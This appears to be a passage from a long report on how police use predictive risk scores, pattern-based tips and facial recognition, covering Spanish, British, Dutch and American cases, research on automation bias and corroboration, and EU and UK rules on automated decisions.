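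Low scores are still disputed. Madrid's regional government found that VioGén had rated three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 as low risk. Four deaths are too few to judge a scoring system. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the region asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating. That percentage could reflect a threshold that is too strict or the rarity of the most dangerous cases. After analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, the Interior Ministry is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). The next government will have to introduce it.

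### Why the field may differ from the experiment

Spanish officers accepted the system's rating 95% of the time, while Dutch officers favoured their own judgement. Part of the explanation may be that the Spanish officers supplied the answers used to calculate the rating. An officer who has just marked "yes" for threats, weapons and jealousy will not be surprised by a high rating. The Dutch researchers, by contrast, deliberately gave officers advice that contradicted professional judgement in more than half of the responses. The Spanish figure is therefore compatible with both selective adherence and automation bias.

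Workload gives officers another reason to leave a score unchanged. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the system less when they have more work, and raising a case's risk level creates more work. Under the current rules, police must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within seven days and a medium one within 30. Over 90 days at the same level, a case would need about 30 assessments if extreme, 13 if high, three if medium and one if low without court measures. An officer who raises a case from low to high may therefore commit colleagues to a dozen extra assessments, as well as more protection. The Dutch officers, by contrast, could choose either location without adding to anyone's work.

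Fear of blame may also discourage officers from raising a low score. If a woman is attacked again after an officer kept the score, the officer can point to the official procedure, whereas an officer who raised it has to defend a personal judgement to colleagues who want the patrol car elsewhere. Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for the final rating. In its findings in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, it also warned that officers without clear instructions on when to intervene may treat similar cases differently.

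Spanish officers cannot lower a score that seems too high, so they may disagree with some of the scores they accept. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an officer who wrongly lowers a score could leave a woman unprotected. But needlessly high scores use up time that police could spend on women in greater danger.

Officers may be able to get around the rule through the questionnaire. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) discusses research in which offender managers in Britain and Canada used their discretion over the inputs to get scores that matched their own judgement. A Spanish officer who expected a score to be too high could similarly mark a doubtful indicator "not known". The system would record the score as accepted, although the officer had in effect overridden it beforehand.

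Researchers have not separated these causes. To measure the effect of workload, for example, they would have to compare similar cases on busy and quiet shifts. Experience with the tool may matter too. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias has mainly appeared in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and Spanish police have used VioGén for almost two decades.

### Individual risk scores in an English force

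Marciniak's own study looked at a score that officers could weigh more freely. In 2018 he interviewed seven people in a medium-sized English police force that had been using automated risk scores for offenders since 2016. The interviewees included offender managers, a neighbourhood sergeant and two chief inspectors.

The score is a person's risk of reoffending multiplied by a harm score. The software estimates the risk with a decision tree, a series of branching questions about the type, number and timing of the person's offences in the past two years. The harm score adds up fixed values, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, for every offence in the person's career that led to a conviction or is still before the courts. Three burglaries therefore add up to 120, more than one murder, and an officer who looked only at the total might not notice why a burglar ranked so high. The officers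 could see both parts of the score, open the person's case files and consult a spreadsheet that explained the calculation.

The interviewees filtered the list by their own criteria, questioned the scores, and weighed them against other priorities and the staff available. They also defended priorities that the scores did not reflect.

But officers had less freedom to ignore the scores altogether. Senior officers who knew less about individual offenders used the scores as a reference point in meetings about resources. Officers also feared being held accountable if they didn't use a score and an incident followed. This fear can make a score influence even officers who disagree with it, because following the ranking is easier to defend than trusting their own impression that an offender they know is calming down.

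The sample probably favours enthusiasts, because the force's business intelligence manager introduced Marciniak to "power users", who had adopted the software early or used it heavily. People who rarely used it might have described more resistance or less understanding. The interviews also cannot show whether the officers' adjustments improved their decisions.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

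American courts offer better evidence on this question, because judges have used risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time. Their errors in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

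An average can hide the difference between good and bad overrides. Another study in the review covered 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of details in the case file, and were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an address in another state, although this did not predict future misconduct particularly well. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only some of it was relevant.

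Overrides can also add bias. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, judges departed from the tool's advice in ways that led to longer sentences for black defendants. The recommendations influenced judges less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were growing dependent on them.

Laboratory studies suggest that people struggle to combine a score with their own judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than a control group did without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. These participants were not judges or police officers, so the result is only a rough guide to what trained staff would do.

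### Explanations with words, pictures or both

Explanations should help an officer tell a good output from a bad one. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. The study used retired officers partly because serving officers hesitated to take part during discussions about new European rules on AI.

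Participants completed eight rounds in which they chose where to send a patrol. In each round, they received a map and investigation notes, such as a diary entry about alleyways that past offenders had used. They had three minutes to choose a hotspot, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice. The researchers divided them into four groups. One group received no explanation of the recommendation, and the others received an explanation as text, visuals or both. The explanations included a confidence score, the factors that contributed most and a similar past case.

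Nobody can prove in real life which hotspot was the right one, so the researchers decided in advance which answers were correct. They measured, among other things, how often participants followed correct advice, rejected incorrect advice, and switched to the AI's choice. No type of explanation detectably changed any of these measures for officers or lay participants.

Both groups did poorly. On average, the retired officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in three. The AI was right in four rounds, and the investigation notes pointed to the right hotspot in five, so following the notes every time would have beaten both averages. The task may be partly to blame, because participants had only limited clues about when to prefer the notes or the AI.

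Explanations did affect how people felt. Retired officers who received explanations with text and visuals rated their trust at about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with about 41 for the others. The groups averaged three officers each, so one unusually high rating could account for much of that difference. Lay participants rated explanations with visuals as more useful than no explanation, but these explanations did not increase their trust. Twelve lay participants said they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

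A force should therefore not treat officers' approval of an explanation as evidence that it improves their decisions. However, neither this experiment nor the one by Selten and colleagues let participants look up the records behind an explanation. Explanations might work better if officers could check them, as they could with "two burglaries at this address, the last on 3 May" but not with "based on historical crime data". A force could test checkable explanations on old cases.

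### A procedure for deciding

*Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) argues that officers need to trust and mistrust AI recommendations at the same time. This is sensible, but a tired officer needs more specific instructions. The following procedure is meant to reduce both automation bias and selective adherence, though researchers have not tested it as a whole in policing.

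| Step | What the officer does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge | Writes down a decision and the main reason before seeing the output | Not isolated: Mehrotra and colleagues had every group choose first, so they could not measure the effect |
| 2. View | Reads the output, its reasons, the base rate and the date of the data | Partly tested: two experiments found no detectable benefit from explanations |
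| 3. Challenge | Looks for evidence against the output and against the first judgement | Not tested directly: one study of judges suggests that relevant extra information helps |
| 4. Decide | Follows or overrides the output and records why | Not tested in these studies |

Asking officers to write down their own judgement before they see the output is meant to keep the output from shaping it. Mehrotra and colleagues give this idea some support by citing research from outside policing, in which measures that force people to think helped them adjust their trust. But writing down a judgement could also make an officer defend it more stubbornly. The Dutch intelligence officers who did their own analysis before consulting CAS used the tool mainly for confirmation.

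The third step is therefore essential, and it has to apply to the officer's opinion as well as the tool's score. For example, an officer might consider a woman's risk high because her former partner has twice waited outside her workplace, while VioGén gives a low score. The officer could ask the employer whether the man had another reason to be there, and check whether the questionnaire already covers this behaviour. If the visits were deliberate and no indicator covers them, the officer has good grounds to raise the level. If the officer thinks the risk is low but the score is high, the Spanish rules do not allow an override, but the officer can still look for a wrong answer on the form and correct it within the 72 hours.

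Cases where the officer and the tool agree also need some checking. In the invented escape-route task, they agreed in 62 cases and were both wrong in six. Real officers and tools probably share more mistakes than that, because both learn from the same crime records. A force could require the third step for every disagreement and for one in ten agreements, chosen at random. In the example, that would mean about 44 checks for every 100 outputs, which would take more than seven hours at ten minutes each. The procedure therefore suits individual risk scores better than alerts about moving cars.

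A force can test the procedure before relying on it, much as Green recommends for human oversight. It could give officers the same set of old cases, have half the officers write down a judgement before seeing the output, and count how many wrong outputs each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. In domestic violence cases, police protection may have prevented the attack, so the outcome may not show whether the prediction was right. For these cases, the force could instead plant mistakes in the questionnaires, as in the test with old map squares, and see which group finds more.

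## Moving from a prediction to a patrol, a visit or a stop

An officer who accepts a prediction still has to choose a response. If a map square has a 0.4% chance of burglary tonight, the officer could drive past, knock on doors or stop a man with a rucksack, and the prediction gives no basis for choosing among them. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, called this the "handoff problem" at the National Academies workshop. Joh blamed the interface between the technology and the police rather than the technology. Agencies and officers may respond differently to the same output, and some responses may do harm that neither the agency nor the developer expected.

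Joh gave the example of an officer who has seen several predictions for one part of town and starts to concentrate on that area without a tip, observation or current prediction to support the choice. The officer has turned short-term forecasts into a lasting opinion of a neighbourhood. An audit of the software would miss this mistake because the officer made it.

### From better locks to an arrest

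The more a response burdens people, the more evidence the police should have before choosing it. The table is a practical guide, and the law may require more.

| Response | Burden on the people affected | What the police need besides the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better locks or street lighting | Usually small | Reports of how the crimes happened, so that the remedy fits |
| Visible patrol | More police attention, and more records of minor offences | Up-to-date local information and clear instructions for the patrol |
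| Home visit | Unwanted attention, which neighbours may notice | Recent, checked information about the person, and a purpose such as offering help |
| Stop | The person is not free to leave | Specific facts suggesting that this person is involved in crime |
| Search | Loss of privacy, and often a long wait | Genuine consent, or good reason to expect evidence of a crime |
| Arrest | Loss of liberty, and possibly of a job or home | Evidence linking the person to a particular offence, and a check for evidence against that link |

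A place-based prediction can support better lighting or a patrol, but it contains no information about any particular person. Suppose a block has a 1 in 250 chance of burglary and 100 people walk through it. Officers who stopped everyone in such blocks would stop, on average, 25,000 people for every burglary. A person-based score concerns an individual, but it estimates what that person may do, while an arrest requires evidence of an offence that has already happened.

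At the same workshop, Nancy La Vigne described a mild response in Newark, New Jersey. A project at Rutgers University mapped where gun violence was concentrated, and residents discussed why so much of it happened around bodegas, which are small neighbourhood shops. They interviewed owners and customers, and the project then installed lighting. Certain violent crimes decreased, but La Vigne mentioned no comparison with similar streets, so the lighting may not have been the cause. If it had no effect, the only loss was the money spent on it.

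How intrusive a visit is depends on how officers choose the address. Knocking on every door in a street to ask about safety singles nobody out, though the criminologist Charlotte Gill told the workshop that such visits seldom give residents any part in designing the response. Officers who visit one house because its occupant has a high score need to know whether the score is still accurate and what they can offer that person.

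American law requires police to have "reasonable suspicion" that a person is involved in crime before stopping them. According to the ACLU of Maine, police need permission or probable cause to believe that a car contains evidence before searching it. Joh pointed out that the Supreme Court has resisted putting a number on reasonable suspicion and lets officers combine tips, informants' information and their own observations. She expects officers to use predictions alongside these sources and doubts that constitutional limits will do much to restrain that use, so a police force that wants firmer limits will have to write its own.

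### Three boxes per shift in Philadelphia

*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, describes an experiment that varied the police response while keeping the software the same. A program called HunchLab drew three boxes, each 500 feet across, in every participating district for each eight-hour shift. The experiment had a three-month phase on property crime in the summer of 2015 and another on violent crime the following winter.

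In each phase, the researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. One group patrolled as usual. In another, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and concentrated on them when they could. Officers in the other two groups also heard about the boxes, but one group assigned a marked car to the boxes and the other an unmarked car.

The researchers found some positive results for marked cars in the property crime phase, and none for the other responses or for violent crime. Marked cars may well deter daytime burglars, who would have no reason to leave because of an unmarked one. But the researchers tested three responses against two kinds of crime, which gave them six chances to find an effect, and each group had only five districts, so a single favourable result is fairly weak evidence. The experiment also had no group in which police sent marked cars to places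 chosen by officers or by a simple count of past crimes, so it cannot show whether the prediction helped or whether a marked car would have worked as well in any busy spot.

Eight researchers also rode along with officers in the marked and unmarked cars and wrote 101 sets of field notes, 79 of them in the property crime phase. Many officers thought the boxes were in the wrong place or changed too late. Two complained that a box had missed a homicide by one block and had not moved in the days afterwards, even though, as they knew, one shooting can lead to a retaliatory shooting nearby. Officers were more comfortable with the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data but let them interpret it themselves.

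The instructions caused at least as much resentment as the predictions. Officers in the dedicated cars did not have to answer radio calls outside their boxes, and the department had received no extra cars to replace them. One pair cursed the project whenever they could not attend a call. Officers were allowed to leave a box to back up a colleague who asked for help, but many did not understand this early in the experiment.

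Some officers found that patrolling the boxes improved their local knowledge. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised by how many of its streets she had never patrolled. Others had time to talk to residents and gather information about recent crimes. These accounts weaken the common complaint that software cannot teach experienced officers anything, although the officers learned by being there rather than from the forecast.

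The field notes also contain an example of the handoff problem. During the violent crime phase, two officers came across a woman who wanted cigarettes and was asking for money outside a shop. They recorded her identity card, told her to move along and planned to complete a pedestrian stop form at the end of the shift. Later that night they told roughly six children playing in a dark street that it was past curfew. Ratcliffe and colleagues consider such work a legitimate part of patrol, and the children were in some danger from traffic. But the software had predicted shootings, robberies, serious assaults and homicides, and nobody had decided whether those predictions justified recording the woman's identity.

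The ride-alongs were not a representative sample of opinion, and a researcher's presence may have changed what officers said or did. They are still better evidence of behaviour than interviews alone, because the researchers saw what happened inside the boxes.

### An app that hands out tasks

One way to deal with the handoff problem is to give officers a task along with the prediction. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, interviewed a British chief inspector who was developing an app to do this. It would direct officers to a hotspot, much as Uber sends drivers to passengers, and might assign them a 20-minute foot patrol there. The chief inspector thought officers preferred fast main roads and so missed hotspots in side streets. The Philadelphia officer's experience of unfamiliar streets suggests that the chief inspector was at least partly right.

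In 2017 and 2019, Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four large British police organisations, including frontline officers, analysts, software developers and people responsible for strategy. They found interviewees through senior contacts and then through other participants, so the sample was not random.

Developers were enthusiastic, but many of the officers who had used predictive tools were sceptical. They said they already knew what the tools predicted, such as that shop theft happens in shopping centres. Several also worried about bias in police records, and one warned that when officers go to hotspots, "hotspots get hotter". An officer who specialised in domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea of a machine replacing his expertise.

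To overcome resistance, the chief inspector and a developer suggested awarding officers points for reaching a hotspot and further points for completing a task, such as checking on a shop that robbers had often targeted. The force could publish the scores and recognise the best performers. But some officers had already said they would switch the software on and rarely follow it, and others said they would switch it off.

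Those were stated intentions, since Sandhu and Fussey did not analyse observations of patrols. Even so, the points system is flawed because it would reward an officer for arriving and completing the task, whether or not the task made sense when they got there. An officer who found the shop closed and dealt with a real problem in the next street would score less than one who marked the task complete and left.

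### How a driving pattern reaches a sheriff's deputy

The Philadelphia officers knew that software had chosen their boxes, but local police may know much less when a prediction comes from another agency. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a secretive US programme that monitors millions of drivers. Tau and Burke interviewed eight anonymous former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents.

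Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, read vehicles' number plates. An algorithm then uses each vehicle's origin, destination and route to flag unusual journeys for a person to inspect. Tau and Burke could not establish exactly how it defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. Border Patrol agents may pass a flag to local police, who find a traffic offence to justify a stop. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the official reason conceals the tip.

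In 2022 federal agents saw that Alek Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and driven back. They also knew that he had met a female colleague at the hotel before a business meeting. Sheriff's deputies stopped his vehicle at the Border Patrol's request. Tau and Burke do not report whether the algorithm or an agent first picked out the trip.

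The deputy who made the stop, Joel Babb, belonged to a WhatsApp group in which federal agents and local officers exchanged tips. He testified that the agents watched travel patterns, but he described their methods only vaguely: "I just know that they have a lot of toys over there." In his written reports he usually called such tips "prior knowledge", so a supervisor or lawyer who read one would know even less than he did about how the agents had produced the tip.

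The stated reason for the stop was that Schott had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage later showed that he had not, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). The deputy questioned him for ten minutes and called for a drug dog. Officers said the dog had detected drugs, then kept Schott at the roadside for more than an hour while they searched his truck and found nothing. Stanley reports that by October 2026 a Texas jury had sided with Schott in a lawsuit over the stop. Stanley names a federal "fusion center", an office where agencies pool intelligence, as the source of the tip, while Tau and Burke name the Border Patrol. If the accounts still differ after a lawsuit, a deputy at the roadside had little chance of assessing the source.

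One intrusive response can lead to another, as happened to Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo. In February 2025, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped his truck for going 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone, after the Border Patrol had suggested the truck might contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found no contraband. The officer then arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor explained that their company delivered packages for immigrant communities and that its customers usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped an attempt to seize the money and truck, but the company's owner estimated the legal costs at $20,000.

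The evidence on how often the flags are right is poor. One former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. After the fruitless search of Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The three may have been describing different sets of stops. The Border Patrol could help settle this by publishing how many vehicles it flagged, how many the police searched and how many contained contraband.

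Its parent agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said that policy, federal law and constitutional protections govern their use, but declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. Several lawmakers were not satisfied. According to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025), Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency asking for details and said the surveillance raised serious constitutional concerns.

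### A financial pattern and an obscured number plate

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that the programme also uses financial data. Its article, *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026), identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington state and Texas. The main evidence came from the prosecution of Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol had stopped in May.

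A document in the case showed that Border Patrol agent Matthew Phelps had searched restricted databases. He reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Phelps also looked at Olson's criminal history, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. By the time the tip reached Sergeant James Beck, it was about a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", as The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes him. Beck told Olson that he had stopped him because his number plate was partly covered.

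Olson did have marijuana products in the car. He said he worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking them home to Wisconsin. The authorities charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute. Unlike the tip about Schott, this one led to evidence, but a single discovery cannot show how many other drivers with similar finances were carrying nothing illegal.

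Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it describes the government as feeding bank records in bulk to an algorithm. The passages quoted from Phelps's document show an agent reviewing databases. They are consistent with a bulk system but do not establish that one exists, or that software rather than Phelps picked out Olson. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* makes the narrower complaint that CBP refuses to explain how it got the records. CBP told 404 Media that its analysis follows the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements, and that disclosing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents.

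### The argument about synthetic suspicion

*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that such programmes let AI create the justification for police action, replacing evidence and human review. It cites an immigration officer who testified about a raid in Oregon. The officer had used a Palantir tool that estimated how likely people were to be at particular addresses, and said he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

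That testimony, the tips to local police and the concealed reasons for stops are reported facts. Laperruque's claim that the suspicion itself is artificial is an argument, and a reasonable objection is that police have always acted on hunches and on tips they could not fully check. One former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that pattern analysis was a more sophisticated version of what agents used to do in the field, which was to learn smugglers' routes and then find a legal basis for a stop.

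The objection would be stronger if anyone knew how well the analysis worked. Suppose drugs turned up in 60 of every 100 vehicles with a certain travel pattern. An officer who knew this would have better grounds for suspicion than many hunches provide, even though software had found the pattern. If the figure were one in 100, the same alert would be a poor reason to stop anyone. An officer who receives a vague tip cannot tell which situation applies. The main problem is therefore that the suspicion is untested. An agent's hunch is also untested, but it cannot cover millions of drivers as the software can.

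Number plate readers raise less difficulty when they flag stolen cars, because an officer can confirm the reported theft before making a stop, whereas an alert about a strange route refers to no offence that the officer could confirm. According to Greenwood, Flock Safety, a leading supplier, said that its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. That figure does not separate pattern analysis from ordinary searches, and "supported" could describe a major or a minor role.

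Stanley recounts that an officer stopped Grace Knowles after a police system had marked her trip as suspicious. The officer asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, and relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. It was sensible to look for evidence outside the database, but he did so only after stopping her, and Knowles had to disprove a suspicion that rested partly on a missing camera record. Without the pamphlet, the stop might have lasted much longer.

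### Why "never the sole ground" is too weak

Police forces often promise that an output will never be the sole ground for action. That promise would have permitted most of these stops on paper, because the officers had another ground. Beck's was an obscured number plate and the Kingsville officer's was a speeding offence. The Texas traffic code offers thousands of reasons to stop a vehicle, as Babb pointed out in his testimony, so an officer who follows any car for long enough can probably find one.

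A better rule would require evidence of the suspected offence from a source that did not rely on the predictive system's output. A traffic violation may justify a traffic stop, but it does not make drug trafficking more likely. The police must also be willing to let the independent evidence count against their suspicion.

| Additional evidence | Does it corroborate the output? |
|---|---|
| An obscured number plate | No, because it has no clear connection with drug trafficking |
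| Another officer repeating the tip | No, because both officers rely on the same source |
| An old conviction | Only weakly, and not if the tool has already counted it |
| A large amount of cash | Only weakly, because legitimate businesses also carry cash |
| A witness who picks the software's match | Sometimes, but less than it seems |
| Records from another source that place the person at the crime scene | Yes, if they are reliable and cover the right time |

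When police have skipped this step after a facial recognition match, they have arrested the wrong people. The software compares a picture of an offender with a database of faces and returns those that look most similar. Laperruque cites at least three reports in the past year of people who, like Angela Lipps, spent months in jail after a wrong match. Gizmodo describes a man in Florida who spent 83 days in jail and lost his job and car, and whose family became homeless. Another man in Florida went to jail despite evidence that he had been hundreds of miles away at the time of the crime.

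These cases cannot be used to estimate how often the software is wrong, because correct matches seldom make the news and some innocent people cannot prove where they were. Before asking for an arrest, an investigator could check work records, receipts or phone locations for the time of the crime. If these show that the suspect was in another state, the investigator should drop the match regardless of its score.

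An agency can instead treat a match as final. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described a match in the agency's face-scanning app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app identifies its holder as a non-citizen. Laperruque treats this as ICE policy, though it is Thompson's account of what officials told him. If the account is accurate, ICE has ruled out corroboration, because no evidence could change the result.

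### When a witness sees the match

An investigator may try to corroborate a facial recognition match by showing the suspect's photograph to a witness. Although the witness saw the offender, their identification may not independently confirm the match. The software returned the suspect because he resembles the offender, and the witness may pick him for the same reason.

An investigator might have reasons other than a line-up to think there is a 50% chance that a suspect is guilty. A witness then views a line-up of six photographs, and would pick the suspect 80% of the time if he is guilty. If he is innocent and the police found him without using his appearance, the witness might pick him only 10% of the time. In that case, a pick raises the probability of guilt to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

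Suppose instead that facial recognition found him among millions of faces. Even if he is innocent, he looks so much like the offender that the witness might pick him 60% of the time. The witness's pick then raises the probability that he is the offender only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The witness may be honest and equally confident in both cases, but the identification adds very little in the second. These percentages are invented, but the problem will arise whenever the software is good at finding lookalikes.

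The police can make this problem worse by showing the witness a single photograph or mentioning that a computer found a match. The witness may then remember the photograph better than the crime, so a later identification in court would not be independent either. Police can help by taking a full description first, choosing other faces that resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does, and having the line-up run by an officer who does not know which photograph came from the software. Even a careful line-up is a poor substitute for evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face.

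A patrol officer following a car has no time for most of these checks. The analyst who sends the tip has the records and usually more time, so the analyst should look for corroboration first and include the result. "Indicators of possible narcotics trafficking" is not enough. The analyst should describe the pattern, give the date of the data, and state whether anyone has evidence of an offence, how often similar flags have proved correct, and what the officer may do. An analyst who has found only an unusual route could write, "Pattern only, no known offence. Do not stop the car on this information."

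## Legal duties, records and responsibility

A note telling patrol officers not to stop a car has little effect unless someone has to read it, keep it and answer for ignoring it. European, British and American laws create some of these duties, but as of December 2026 they are patchy, and several of the most relevant have not yet taken effect.

### What "solely" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, bans one kind of predictive policing. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their behaviour or finances.

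Because the ban includes the word "solely", whether it applies depends on the human contribution. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines interpret the word to mean that other elements take a prediction outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful. The Act also exempts tools that support a human assessment, as long as that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

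Suppose software gives two 19-year-olds the same high score because of their addresses, debts and friends. One officer reads the first man's score, finds nothing else on file and approves a home visit. This is probably unlawful, because the officer's approval adds no facts and the prediction still rests solely on profiling. Another officer already has a witness who saw the second man carrying a television out of a burgled house, and uses the score to decide how urgently to follow this up. This use is probably lawful.

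The exemption can be easier to meet than this example suggests. *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, places a reoffending score for young suspects in detention outside the ban, because verifiable facts already link them to a crime. It treats people with convictions the same way. The ban therefore mainly protects people who have never been arrested or convicted.

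The ban also does not depend on how well a tool works. FPF describes an investigation which found that OxRec, an algorithm the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year, misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. That would be roughly 11,000 misjudgements a year about people who already had a link to the justice system.

Article 11 of the EU's police data directive, Directive 2016/680, forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. "Solely" here concerns whether a human took part in the decision, whereas in the AI Act's ban it concerns what the prediction is based on. An officer who confirms a score because the suspect "seems the type" has arguably taken part in the decision,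 but has added only another judgement of personality to the prediction.

A decision may count as automated in law even if a human takes the final step. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cites the case to show that one organisation may produce the score and another act on it. The ruling interpreted general data protection law, but the police directive has similar wording. A force whose patrols stop every car that an analysis unit flags should not assume that having an officer at the roadside makes the decision a human one.

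In *Ligue des droits humains*, its 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, the Court required human reviewers to use objective criteria. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review. One reason was opacity: it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, and the passenger would then struggle to challenge the result in court. The judgment covers only passenger data, so it does not settle what police may do with a model that predicts burglaries.

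### European duties that start in 2027

Person-based tools that the AI Act does not ban usually fall into its high-risk class. The high-risk list, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending "not solely on the basis of the profiling of natural persons". It also covers tools that assess who may become a victim, and the AI Act Service Desk calls domestic violence assessments a classic example. Spain's VioGén would be high-risk if it counts as AI, which is uncertain because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

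Place-based tools fall outside the high-risk class if they make no predictions about individuals. The Dutch system CAS would therefore have been outside it, even though intelligence officers made its output more intrusive by adding suspects' names to its map squares. Classification depends on the software's intended purpose, and Cuatrecasas, a law firm, notes that human involvement does not take a system out of the class. These interpretations could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was published in May as a draft for discussion.

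Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse them. Under Article 26, the police force must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires the force to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

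These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| European rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for new police tools | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older police tools, unless a significant redesign brings them in sooner | 2 August 2030 |

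A developer that puts a risk score on the market in November 2027 and does not change its design gets a 32-month grace period. This covers every unit of the same type and model, so a police force could buy the score in 2029 and have no high-risk duties until August 2030. Before buying, the force should ask when the first unit went on the market.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

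The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. From December 2027, the stricter training duty in Article 26 will apply to people who oversee high-risk tools, but not to analysts who read burglary maps.

The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing an output and does not protect an overseer who rejects one, which leaves both matters to the police force. Member states decide whether public authorities can face fines. Tools used only for national security are exempt, and FPF points out that the Commission's guidelines do not define the boundary between national security and policing.

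### Britain: a statutory test and voluntary principles

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the main rules come from data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions by the police, and the changes took effect in February 2026. Police previously needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about a person solely by automation. They now need that authority, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about race, health or biometric identity.

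Under the new section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. If the decision was solely automated, the force must tell the person affected, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The force can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision. The law does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about particular cases.

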